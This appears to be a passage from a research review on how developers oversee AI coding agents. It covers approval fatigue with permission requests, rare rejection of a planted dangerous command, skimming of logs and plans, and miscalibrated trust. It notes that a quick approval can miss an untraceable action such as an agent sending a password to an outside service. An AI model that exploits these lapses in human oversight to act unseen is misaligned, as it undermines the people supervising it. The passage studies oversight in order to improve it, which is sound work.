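Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Wu and colleagues also ran a survey about similar habits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports usage records and a test in which 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones.

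| Finding | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 67% check the agent's reasoning, logs or steps | Salerno and colleagues | Survey |
| 42% sometimes cut short or skip its reasoning because of time, fatigue or overload | Salerno and colleagues | Survey |
| 34% skim permission requests | Salerno and colleagues | Survey |
| 20% log or audit the agent's actions | Wu and colleagues | Survey |
| 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review | Wu and colleagues | Survey |
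| Users approve 97% of permission requests | Anthropic | Usage records |
| 14% of testers rejected the dangerous command | Anthropic | Test with a planted request |

The figures of 67 and 20 per cent come from different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Salerno and colleagues asked how people review an agent's work, and someone who only glances at its steps could truthfully tick the box. Wu and colleagues asked about precautions against security and privacy risks, and in that context logging or auditing suggests a more systematic check. Together, the answers suggest that many people sometimes look at a record but few examine one routinely.

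The approval rate is hard to interpret on its own because most requests are for safe commands, and a user who read every one might also approve 97 per cent. The planted command is better evidence because there was a right answer. Testers rejected it about 17 per cent of the time early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This fits the evidence in the FAA standard that frequent routine events make a signal harder to detect. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing these requests with an automated check.

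Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual actions. Some users who reject a plan may only want a different approach. Still, the difference fits the interviews and the study of four engineers, where people also gave most attention to the plan.

Approving an action does not always mean accepting its result. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of about 6,000 sessions in which only 44 per cent of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version. Developers may approve an edit quickly because they expect to review it later. But a later review would miss an action that leaves no trace in the code, such as sending a password to an outside service.

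People who check an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its actions closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 per cent of respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The difference was not significant. But respondents who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, reported closer review of four of the seven types of action. A concrete record of changes may encourage people to check, or careful people may be more likely to inspect diffs.

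Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard of and how many actions they approved. A general warning that agents make mistakes may therefore do little to make developers review actions more closely.

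Many people who do not examine logs still want them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58 per cent wanted lasting information or audit logs. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In 35 per cent of the answers, developers called for a clearer view of what the agent was doing and why. One developer asked for "a persistent, reviewable action log".

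This demand is weak evidence that people would read a log during a task. Some of those interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had given up on the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it. A log can be worth keeping even if nobody reads it until something goes wrong, as the bell log was on the Royal Majesty. For use during the task, one interviewee's suggestion is more promising. They wanted a picture of the file system that showed where the agent had been and what it had seen. This would show the history in a layout developers already know, as a line on a map does for a vehicle's route.

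### Why feeling well calibrated is not enough

Surveys can also ask people directly whether they trust a system the right amount. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Each chose one system and reported how well it explained itself, how accurate it seemed, how well they understood it, how much they trusted and relied on it, and whether their trust matched its performance.

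People who trusted their system more were also more likely to say that their trust was well calibrated, with a correlation of 0.63. This does not establish that trust and calibration go together, because Rehman did not measure how well any system performed or record which type each person had chosen.

Measuring whether trust is calibrated requires the system's real success rate as well as the person's estimate of it. Suppose two people believe that their assistants are right 95 per cent of the time, and say that their trust matches the assistants' performance. If the first assistant is right 95 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent, their answers to the survey would be identical, although only the first person's trust is calibrated. Rehman acknowledges that people who trust a system may simply feel confident in their trust, even when it is excessive. A larger survey would have the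 same problem.

People may overrate their understanding too. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73 per cent said they fully understood how their agent behaved, but in the interviews almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups were different, but explaining something aloud may also reveal gaps that a survey answer does not. The railway signallers may have overrated their own understanding in the same way.

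Rehman's results differ from the railway study's in that perceived accuracy was more strongly related to trust than perceived understanding was. Rehman's participants had chosen different systems, which probably varied in accuracy, whereas all the signallers used ARS. This supports the simpler explanation of the railway result, that differences in reliability can affect trust only when there are differences to notice.

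### Where the evidence from work agrees with the laboratory

Each method leaves out something that a designer of history displays would need to know.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | How people divide their time and when they step in | Whether stepping in was right, unless someone checks the outcome |
| Session and usage records | What the system did and what the user clicked | What the user read or understood |
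| Interviews | Why people check some things and skip others | How common a habit is |
| Surveys | How common people say a habit is | Whether they behave as they say, or whether their trust matches the system's performance |

Better recordings only partly solve the problem in the second row. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which recorded the screens of ten developers as they used a coding agent, points out that an open window does not prove that anyone is looking at it. People can also read without moving the cursor. Eye tracking would help, but it would not show what people had understood.

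Despite these gaps, both kinds of research show that people give little attention to a running record while they work. Developers rarely watch an agent's log, and the students who defended a simulated ship hardly looked at their table of changes.

People can also miss a wrong result when the process looks plausible. The developers treated the plan as an account of the work, much as participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

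The evidence is less consistent on whether people check more when the stakes are higher. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70 per cent said they supervised an agent more closely when the work was important or risky. Yet students who used the Recommender did not open its fuller display more often when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. They may have had stronger safeguards elsewhere, or agents that made more routine requests. But a designer should not assume that operators will open a detailed record because the stakes are high.
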